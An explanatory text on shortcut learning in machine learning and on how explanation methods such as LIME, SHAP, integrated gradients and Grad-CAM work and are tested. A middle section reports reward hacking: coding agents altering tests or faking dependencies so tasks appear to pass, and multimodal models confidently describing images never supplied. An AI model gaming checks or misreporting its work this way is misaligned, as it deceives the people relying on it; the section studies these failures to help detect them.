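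The asthma pattern came from medical practice, but other shortcuts come from the way people collect data. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier of a type that predates deep networks. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces.) About a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard collection of 9,963 images carried a tag naming their source, and the classifier used the tag to recognise horses. Removing the tag greatly reduced its confidence that a picture showed a horse, and adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". A deep network that also scored well on the collection did not rely on the tag, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that software had added to make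 the pictures square.

Chest X-rays provide stronger evidence, because researchers could vary the shortcut and measure the result. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels marked 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital as pneumonia, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

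A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on those from Indiana University's network. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test. The network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so much of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

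Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The second network looked far better in an ordinary test but did worse on the X-rays from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap in the second row is too large to be due to chance.

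During the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. A model could then score well by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and found that the models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. They also took an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. This changed the models' output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

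Testing a model at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over from one dataset to the other, so some of the performance the models kept on the second dataset may still have come from shortcuts. Careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in one public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. The damage to patients was probably small, since DeGrave judged clinical use of these models to be "rare or nonexistent" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

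### Answering questions about images without the image

Newer models that handle both text and images can take a shortcut by relying on the text instead of the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) questioned leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images they had not attached. They asked, for example, what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed. On average, the models described details of the missing image, without any sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose missing scans, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases more often than normal results, and these diseases included heart attacks and skin cancers that would need urgent treatment.

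On six widely used benchmarks, four such models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. Part of this is luck. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about 50% right, which is over 60% of the score of a model that normally gets 80% right. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model that cannot process images on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not seen before, it beat all the leading models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, which luck can't explain. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

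The clues can be very simple. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that "2" is the right answer to more than half of the counting questions in one visual benchmark. In another, where models must pick the closer of two objects, books are the right answer to 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the behaviour to the usual training objective, with an argument similar to the hospital example. If the question alone makes the answer nearly certain, a model that ignores the image has almost the same training error as one that uses it, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. In ten subject areas, at least one of five models answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. The image added between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the area.

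Asadi and colleagues, who do not claim that models never use images, tried to isolate the image's contribution by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without it. This removed about three quarters of the questions. On those left in a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. This probably exaggerates the problem, since random guessing among the five options would get 20%. The deletion seems to have left questions whose wording points to a wrong answer.

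### Agents that pass the test without doing the task

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to a high score, or reward. The reward only approximates what the developers want, so an agent can earn a high reward without doing the intended task. This is called reward hacking. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that learned to pause the game of Tetris so that it could not lose. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a network that ignored the flippers in a pinball video game and scored without limit by nudging the table, which would have ended the game on a real machine.

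Current examples come from programming agents, whose reward usually depends on whether the finished code passes a set of tests. An agent can sometimes pass by altering the tests, writing code that works only for the tested cases, or finding a copy of the official solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that training reinforces such behaviour just as it would a real solution, because the reward is the same. Developers can remove the loopholes they know about before training, but according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), this isn't enough on its own, since more capable agents may find others nobody anticipated.

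An image classifier can use only the shortcuts in its data, but an agent can create one. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents had to set up software that needed parts they did not have, and some made substitutes so that the setup would appear to work. Telling them not to do this made it less common but did not stop it, and some agents broke a rule they had just quoted. The samples were small. Researchers can detect some of these substitutes with tests that the agent never sees, just as they can detect a classifier's shortcuts by testing it on X-rays from a new hospital.

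### When is a pattern a shortcut?

The pattern behind a shortcut may be real and useful, even though the word "shortcut" suggests that the model has done something wrong. At the first hospital in the example, the marker model does better, at 90% against 80%. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk, Caruana pointed out that an insurer forecasting deaths and costs should use the asthma pattern, because patients with asthma do die less often under current care. The same pattern is dangerous when used to decide who needs that care. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a model that judges from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. He called this "not wrong per se", but a physician would expect the result to reflect signs of disease and so might count the patient's age twice.

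Researchers define "shortcut" in two ways that can conflict. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a rule that fails in new conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines it as a rule based on features that are irrelevant to the intended task, and the intention can change. For example, water in the background is irrelevant to classifying a bird by its body but relevant to classifying it by its habitat. The asthma rule might pass a test at any hospital that rushes asthma patients to intensive care, so by the first definition it may not look like a shortcut until a hospital acts on it and stops admitting them.

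Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube, which is easier to detect than the collapse. A model that relies on the tube could do well at hospitals everywhere and still miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated. To catch this, a developer would have to test the model on untreated patients, which she might not think to do unless she already suspected that it was using the tube.

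## How do the main explanation methods work?

An explanation that highlighted the chest tube might alert a developer to the model's reliance on it, even if the developer had never suspected it. Researchers have proposed many explanation methods, but an operator is likely to come across only a few. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review of 36 studies, found SHAP in about 21, Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 of 15 experts on language technology mentioned SHAP, 7 mentioned LIME and 6 mentioned gradient methods.

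These methods may not be the best ones, since *Prescribing a dose of transparency* attributes their frequent use in healthcare research to popularity rather than systematic comparison. Many medical models also come without any explanation; *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found an explanation method in only 40 of 213 studies. These figures describe what researchers use, and hospitals and banks may use something else.

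### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour on altered copies of the input. For a text, it deletes words at random. For an image, it greys out some patches of similar pixels, and for a patient's measurements it changes the numbers. It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs. It then fits a linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

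In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the black box, x is the original input and z is an altered copy. The squared term is the gap between the two models' outputs on z. D is the distance between x and z, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Ω penalises complexity, which in practice limits the explanation to a fixed number of features, such as ten.

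The operator usually sees a bar chart of the features that pushed the output up or down. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted online posts into "atheism" and "Christianity" with 94% accuracy on test data. The bars showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. For an image, the software can show the patches that favoured the answer and grey out the rest. Both kinds of explanation show which features matter for cases close to the one being explained.

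The width determines what counts as close. In an invented example, a model uses blood pressure to predict a patient's risk of dying. It gives a risk of 40% at a pressure of 80, 35% at 100, 30% at 120, 25% at 140 and 70% at 160. The patient's pressure is 120, and LIME's copies have these five pressures. With a width of 10, the copies at 100 and 140 get a weight of about 2% and the outer two get almost none. The fitted line then falls by 5 percentage points for every 20 points of pressure. With a width of 100, the inner copies get a weight of 96% and the outer ones 85%, and the line rises by 4.75 percentage points for every 20 points of pressure. The choice of width would therefore change whether a clinician reads that higher pressure lowers this patient's risk or raises it.

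This can happen with the real software too. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) showed mathematically that a feature's weight can change sign as the width changes. *s-LIME* (2022) explained a prediction for one wine from a standard dataset at three widths. The explanations differed drastically, and at a width of 0.1 all the weights were zero. A very narrow neighbourhood contains almost no copies, so there is little to fit. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* therefore recommends large widths, but at a large enough width every copy counts equally and the explanation is no longer local.

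According to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), the usual default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 3 for a model with 16 features. Not all researchers use this default. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1 and 200 copies per case, while *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used 5,000 copies. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports that there is no widely accepted rule for choosing the width when the model's true structure is unknown, which is when people want an explanation.

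Because LIME alters its copies of a case at random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *TRACE* (2026) calls this problem structural to LIME. Using more copies reduces the variation but takes longer. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to run 5,000 copies through a model built from decision trees, but about 10 minutes to explain one output of a large image network.

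LIME can also explain a prediction only in terms of the pieces that the software can remove. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The brown tint is in every patch of the image, so no selection of patches can explain the label.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's settings were chosen by rules of thumb. They started instead from the properties that a fair division of credit should have, and arrived at Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Their method is called SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

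Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a risk score of 60. Without her income or debt as inputs, the score would be 10. With income alone it would be 30, and with debt alone it would be 20. Together, the two features raise the score by 50, but each one's share of the increase depends on which one is added first.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 30 (from 30 to 60) |
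| Debt first | 40 (from 20 to 60) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The Shapley value of a feature is its average over all the possible orders, so income gets 30 and debt gets 20. For n features, the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. Here v(S) is the score when the model is given only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, the fraction is always 1/2, so income gets ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (60 − 20) = 30.

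The contributions always add up to the difference between the starting score and the final one, here 10 + 30 + 20 = 60. Lundberg and Lee call this "local accuracy". They also require that a missing feature has a contribution of zero, and that a feature's contribution never falls when a change to the model increases the feature's effect on the score or leaves it the same. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

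One number per feature does not show how the features work together. *InstaSHAP* (2025) illustrates this limit with synthetic data. Suppose a second lender's model also gives a score of 10 with neither feature and 60 with both, but 40 with income alone and 30 with debt alone. Income now adds 30 and debt adds 20 in either order, so the features act separately. In the first model, each feature matters more when the other is known, yet the SHAP values are the same. A loan officer therefore cannot tell from these values whether the score would be 30 or 40 if the debt were unknown.

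SHAP values usually appear as a row of bars leading from the starting score to the final one. Developers also plot the values for many cases at once to get a global picture. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a 2026 review, 21 of the 22 studies that explained their models used SHAP. These studies mostly showed bar charts or "beeswarm" plots, in which each dot is one person's SHAP value for one feature, and most often listed 20 features.

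Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score for every possible set of features. There are 4 sets for two features but over a million for 20. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, uses only a sample of the sets and fits a linear model to the results, much like LIME. Unlike LIME, it gives the most weight to sets with very few features or nearly all of them. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the fit gives the Shapley values. A faster version for models built from decision trees uses the structure of the trees.

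### What "unknown" means in SHAP

Most models can't run with a feature left blank. To get the score for "income alone", SHAP keeps the applicant's income, fills in other people's debts one after another, and averages the outputs. These people make up the background distribution. SHAP therefore explains why the applicant's score differs from the average score of that group, and the explanation depends on which group is used.

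In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average in a background group of patients. The toy formula for pneumonia has a weight of 0.03 for age. If the background patients are 50 years old on average, a 70-year-old's age adds 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 to the score. If they come from a geriatric ward with an average age of 80, the same patient's age subtracts 0.3. Both values are correct, but an operator who doesn't know which group the developer chose can't interpret them.

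Developers usually take the background from the training data. The SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 cases, according to *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026). That study, of a camera on the Hubble Space Telescope, used 250 cases and found no benefit from more. A larger background takes more computation because the model has to run on every background case for every set of features. With 200 sets and 100 cases, one explanation takes 20,000 runs. *RelShap* (2026) cites evidence that a heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated background can substantially distort the values. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measured how much repeated explanations of the same case differ, and recommends checking the few top-ranked features in particular, because people usually read those.

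Correlated features cause a harder problem. People with large mortgages, for example, tend to have high incomes. If the software fills in debts without regard to income, it may run the model on someone who earns £15,000 a year and owes £900,000. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's output for this imaginary person may be meaningless, but it is still included in the average.

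The alternative is to fill in only debts typical of people with the applicant's income. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way, using the conditional distribution, but approximated it with the marginal distribution, which ignores the correlation between features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They imagine a model that outputs feature A and ignores feature B. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always match. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above the average, and SHAP divides that ½ between the features. The marginal method gives all of it to A, but the conditional method gives ¼ to each because knowing B reveals A, so B gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

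Which result is better depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose A is an applicant's postcode and B is her ethnicity. The marginal method correctly gives ethnicity no credit, since the model ignores it. The conditional method gives ethnicity some credit, which misdescribes the calculation but might alert a regulator that the model is using postcode as a proxy for ethnicity. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) likewise preferred the marginal method for loan applicants, who want to know how the model reached its decision, and the conditional method for biologists, who want to learn from a model which genes matter. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposed adding knowledge of which features cause which. A feature could then get credit for both its direct effect and its effect through other features, but someone has to supply the causal knowledge.

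### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

Shapley values take a lot of computation for images, where every pixel is a feature, so developers of image models more often use gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. One pass backwards through the network from the output gives the gradients for all pixels. People who make adversarial examples use the same calculation. Explaining an output with gradients requires access to the inside of the network.

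A plain saliency map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced for image networks, shows the size of the gradient at each pixel:

saliency of pixel i = |∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Here F(x) is the network's score for one answer, such as "pneumonia". The operator sees a dark picture with bright specks where a small change would affect the score most. The picture does not show how much each input contributed to the score. In the toy formula, the gradient is 0.03 for age and 1.6 for fever, but a 70-year-old's age adds 2.1 to the score, more than the fever adds.

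Plain gradients fail when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the feature has the value 2, it is responsible for the entire score, but the gradient is zero because a small change to the feature would not change the score. For the same reason, a very obvious patch of pneumonia in an X-ray could be missing from the saliency map.

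Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, is to add up the gradients along a path from a neutral input, the baseline, to the actual one. For an image, the baseline is often a completely black picture, and the software brightens it step by step until it becomes the real image. For pixel i the formula is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where x is the image, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all image). The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the formula multiplies it by the pixel's total change. In the example of the score that levels off, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The feature changed by 2, so it gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the entire score.

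As with SHAP, the contributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* used 50 steps.

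The map shows which pixels account for the difference between the image and the baseline. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a model that grades diabetic eye disease, the map concentrated on a few spots that seemed to be lesions. The edges of the lesions counted in favour of the grade and their centres against it, which suggests that the network was responding to the boundary.

The choice of baseline can change the map a great deal. A pixel that is the same in the image and the baseline gets no credit, even if the model relied on it. For example, air from a collapsed lung looks black on an X-ray, so integrated gradients would give it almost no credit with a black baseline but could give it a lot with a white one.

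Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they start from the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. Both numbers are 0 at the baseline, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because the output depends only on that number at every point on the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues grant that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

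The researchers who introduced integrated gradients derived it from a list of requirements and argued that it was the only method of its kind to meet them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original proofs, and they supply new sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meets. But Shapley values are also the only solution to a reasonable list of requirements, so an operator can't use a proof of this kind to decide between methods.

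### Grad-CAM heatmaps

Grad-CAM produces the coloured heatmaps that clinicians often see laid over a scan. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 31 of the 47 studies that explained their models' outputs used it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that record how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Detectors in the network's early layers respond to edges and colours, while those in its last convolutional layer tend to respond to parts of objects.

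The method has two steps. It first measures how much each feature map matters for the answer, by averaging the gradient of the answer's score over all the cells in the map:

wₖ = average over all cells of ∂y / ∂Aₖ

Here y is the score and Aₖ is the k-th feature map. It then adds up the maps, weighted by these numbers, and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σ wₖ × Aₖ)

Suppose a network has two detectors, one for cloudy tissue with a weight of 0.5 for pneumonia, and one for clear lung with a weight of −0.3. In one cell of the heatmap, the readings are 4 and 1, which gives 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, so the cell looks hot. In another, the readings are 0 and 5, which gives −1.5, but the heatmap shows this as zero. The clinician can therefore see where there was evidence for pneumonia, but not where there was evidence against it.

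Grad-CAM shows which regions of an image counted in favour of a given answer. It takes little computation, since it needs only one ordinary run of the network and part of a backward one. It also separates the possible answers better than plain gradients do. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that earlier pixel-based methods gave nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog", while Grad-CAM highlighted only the named animal.

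The heatmaps lack fine detail. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer's maps had 14 × 14 cells, which the software stretches to the size of the image and smooths. If an X-ray shows an area 35 centimetres wide, each cell covers 2.5 centimetres, which is too coarse to show whether the network used a thin fracture line or the tissue around it. A developer can choose an earlier layer with a finer grid, but the heatmaps then distinguish much less well between the network's possible answers. A heatmap over the right place also doesn't show what the network detected there, and would look much the same whether the network had responded to a collapsed lung or to the tube beside it.

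Many newer models are transformers, which process an image or text as a sequence of pieces and use a mechanism called attention to control how much each piece draws on the others. *WebXAII* (2025) reports that older explanation methods have had difficulty with these models, so researchers often display the attention itself. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that information also reaches the output by other routes. *TRACE* cites later work that found attention weights do not reliably match the importance of the features.

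### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give this example: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." The lender can give the applicant one or more such statements without revealing how the model works.

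To find the smallest such change, Wachter and colleagues hold the model fixed and search for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model's output f(x′) is close to the desired output y′, and the second is small when x′ is close to the original input x. The software increases λ, the weight on the first term, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, which can produce several counterfactuals for the same person.

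Everything depends on how the distance d compares a change in one feature with a change in another. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies between people. A change of £5,000 then counts as small if incomes vary widely. This distance also tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, which makes the sentence short.

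The choice of distance measure changed the explanations for a network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score, and race. The network predicted that one student, with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, would do slightly better than average. With a plain squared distance, the nearest hypothetical student with an average prediction had a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. With the recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34. For other students, the plain distance produced impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

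The same experiment showed how a counterfactual can expose a bias. For each black student in the examples, the explanation changed both the exam score and the student's race to reach an average prediction. For the white students, it changed only the exam score.

A counterfactual describes the model's behavior, so acting on it may not have the expected effect. In the toy formula, crackling sounds in the lungs raise the score, but they are a sign of the disease, not its cause. A drug that silenced them would lower the score but leave the patient just as ill. Counterfactuals from the pneumonia models that linked asthma to lower risk would have been worse, suggesting that a patient would be safer if she had asthma.

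Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that the advice can fail even when the only goal is to change the model's decision. They imagine a bank that grants a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, for a total of $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to her savings. That would bring her total to $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so she would get the loan with a raise of $10,000 instead of $25,000.

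Acting on a counterfactual can also fail to change the prediction. In Karimi and colleagues' other example, farmers learn from a counterfactual that a rice field at a higher altitude would produce more. But moving the field uphill also lowers the temperature, so the predicted harvest may not change. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed to work in general only if the features a person changes have no effect on the other features. They propose searching for the action that takes the least effort, taking its side effects into account, which requires a model of what causes what. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Karimi and others later proved that nobody can guarantee a successful action without knowing that causal model in full.

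Wachter and colleagues openly left out causal models, which they considered too difficult to build accurately and explain to the public. They argued that counterfactuals are useful without them, for instance to find errors in the data. An applicant who reads that a higher income would have secured the loan can check whether the bank recorded her income correctly, without knowing how income affects savings. Counterfactuals are still fairly rare in medical research. Of the 121 studies in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 61 explained their models, and 3 of those used counterfactuals.

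### Similar cases

Some methods explain an output by showing other cases. A diagnostic program might display the five past X-rays most similar to the new one, along with each patient's confirmed diagnosis. To find them, the software usually runs every stored image through the network and saves the activations of one layer, which are the outputs of its units. It does the same for the new image and picks the stored images with the smallest distance

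‖a(x) − a(xᵢ)‖

where a(x) is the list of activations for the new image and a(xᵢ) the list for stored image i. A clinician can then judge for herself whether the past cases are really comparable. This answers the question "Which known cases does the model treat as similar to this one?"

The result depends on the measure of distance and on the layer, because images that are close in an early layer may share little more than brightness. The pictures also don't show which shared features made them close. Five X-rays with cloudy lungs might have been selected because they all carry the same hospital's marker.

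Influence functions estimate which training examples led to a model's answer by approximating how the output would change if a given example had counted for slightly more or less during training. An influential example need not resemble the new case. Like explanations that show similar cases, influence functions require access to the training cases, which may contain other patients' private data. Both approaches are uncommon in practice, and only two of the 127 oral cancer studies used similar cases to support decisions.

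### Human concepts

Feature attribution scores the pixels in an image, but clinicians think about fluid, scars and swelling. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for checking whether a network's answers depend on a concept a person has chosen.

To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects about 30 pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a small linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The direction in which the activations change most directly from "random" to "striped" is the concept vector, v. For each picture of a zebra, she then calculates

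S = ∇h(a) · v

where a is the list of activations for the picture and h is the score for "zebra" as a function of them. S is positive if pushing the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If 160 of 200 pictures give a positive number, the score is 0.8.

The output is one bar per concept for a whole class of images. It shows whether a concept generally pushes the model towards that class, but doesn't explain a particular patient's result. The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so 0.8 could mean that stripes matter a great deal in most pictures or only very slightly.

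The choice of example pictures matters most. When Kim and colleagues built a concept from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the closest matches were pinstripes, probably because of the executives' suits. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector with some score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the process, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The researcher also has to think of the concept first, so a team that had not considered chest tubes would not collect pictures of them.

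Schut and colleagues used a related method to find AlphaZero's chess concepts, but they searched the network for directions that had no human name yet. Concept bottleneck models are instead designed to predict named concepts before giving an answer.

### Choosing between the methods

Operators can rarely choose the explanation method, but they can ask which one their software uses and how the developer set it up. The table assumes the most common version of each method. Checking whether any of these outputs is faithful to the model requires separate tests.

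| Method | Access needed | Cost per explanation | Question answered | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs only | Often thousands of model runs | Which features matter for cases close to this one? | Changes with the neighbourhood width and between runs |
| SHAP | Outputs and background cases | Often thousands of runs, far less for decision trees | Why does this score differ from the group's average? | Depends on the background; correlated features distort it |
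| Saliency map | Inside of the network | One forward and one backward run | Which pixels would change the score most if altered slightly? | Misses features whose effect has levelled off |
| Integrated gradients | Inside of the network | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Which pixels account for the difference from the baseline? | Gives no credit to pixels that match the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Inside of a convolutional network | One forward and part of a backward run | Which regions counted in favour of this answer? | Coarse; hides evidence against the answer |
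| Counterfactual | Outputs, and gradients in Wachter's version | A search, often repeated from several starting points | What would have had to be different? | Depends on the distance measure; may fail as advice |
| Similar cases | Inside of the network and stored cases | One run and a search of the stored cases | Which known cases does the model treat as similar? | Doesn't show in what respect they are similar |
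| Concept vectors | Inside of the network and example pictures | Hundreds of small classifiers per concept | Does this concept generally favour this answer? | Tests only concepts that someone thought of |

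## How is an explanation checked against the model?

A researcher can check an explanation directly only if she knows what actually caused the model's output, and then she would not need the explanation. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this the lack of a "ground truth". Researchers therefore test an explanation's faithfulness to the model indirectly. They remove the features that the explanation marked as important, scramble the model, or build a model for which they already know what determines the output.

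### Removing the important features

If a heatmap of the clinician's X-ray is faithful, greying out its hottest area should lower the model's 87% probability more than greying out other areas. A deletion test removes pixels in steps, from most to least important, and records the probability at each step. In an invented example, a quarter of the pixels are removed at a time. The probability falls from 87% to 40%, 20%, 15% and 10% in the heatmap's order, and from 87% to 75%, 55%, 30% and 10% in random order. The average is 34% for the heatmap's order and 51% for random order, and a lower average is better. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a faster rise in probability is better.

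An X-ray with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the removed pixels mattered. Hooker and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. In photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way got 63.53% right. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, so the original network must have failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like these.

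The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. A test that blackens pixels can't detect reliance on an area that is already black, the same problem that integrated gradients has with a black baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) showed that the choice of replacement strongly affects which explanation methods rank best. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, adds that the result can also depend on the size of the pieces removed and on whether the test tracks the probability of the model's answer or of the correct one.

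One remedy is to train the model on altered inputs from the start, so that the altered inputs used in the test resemble its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness. But a hospital that buys a finished model cannot do this. An explanation method can also be designed to score well on the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) generates explanations by optimising the insertion and deletion scores directly, which makes a high score weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful.

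### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They used an explanation method to rank the pixels of every image in a collection, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks on the result. If the method had found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly. They tested 18 versions of explanation methods on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks each time.

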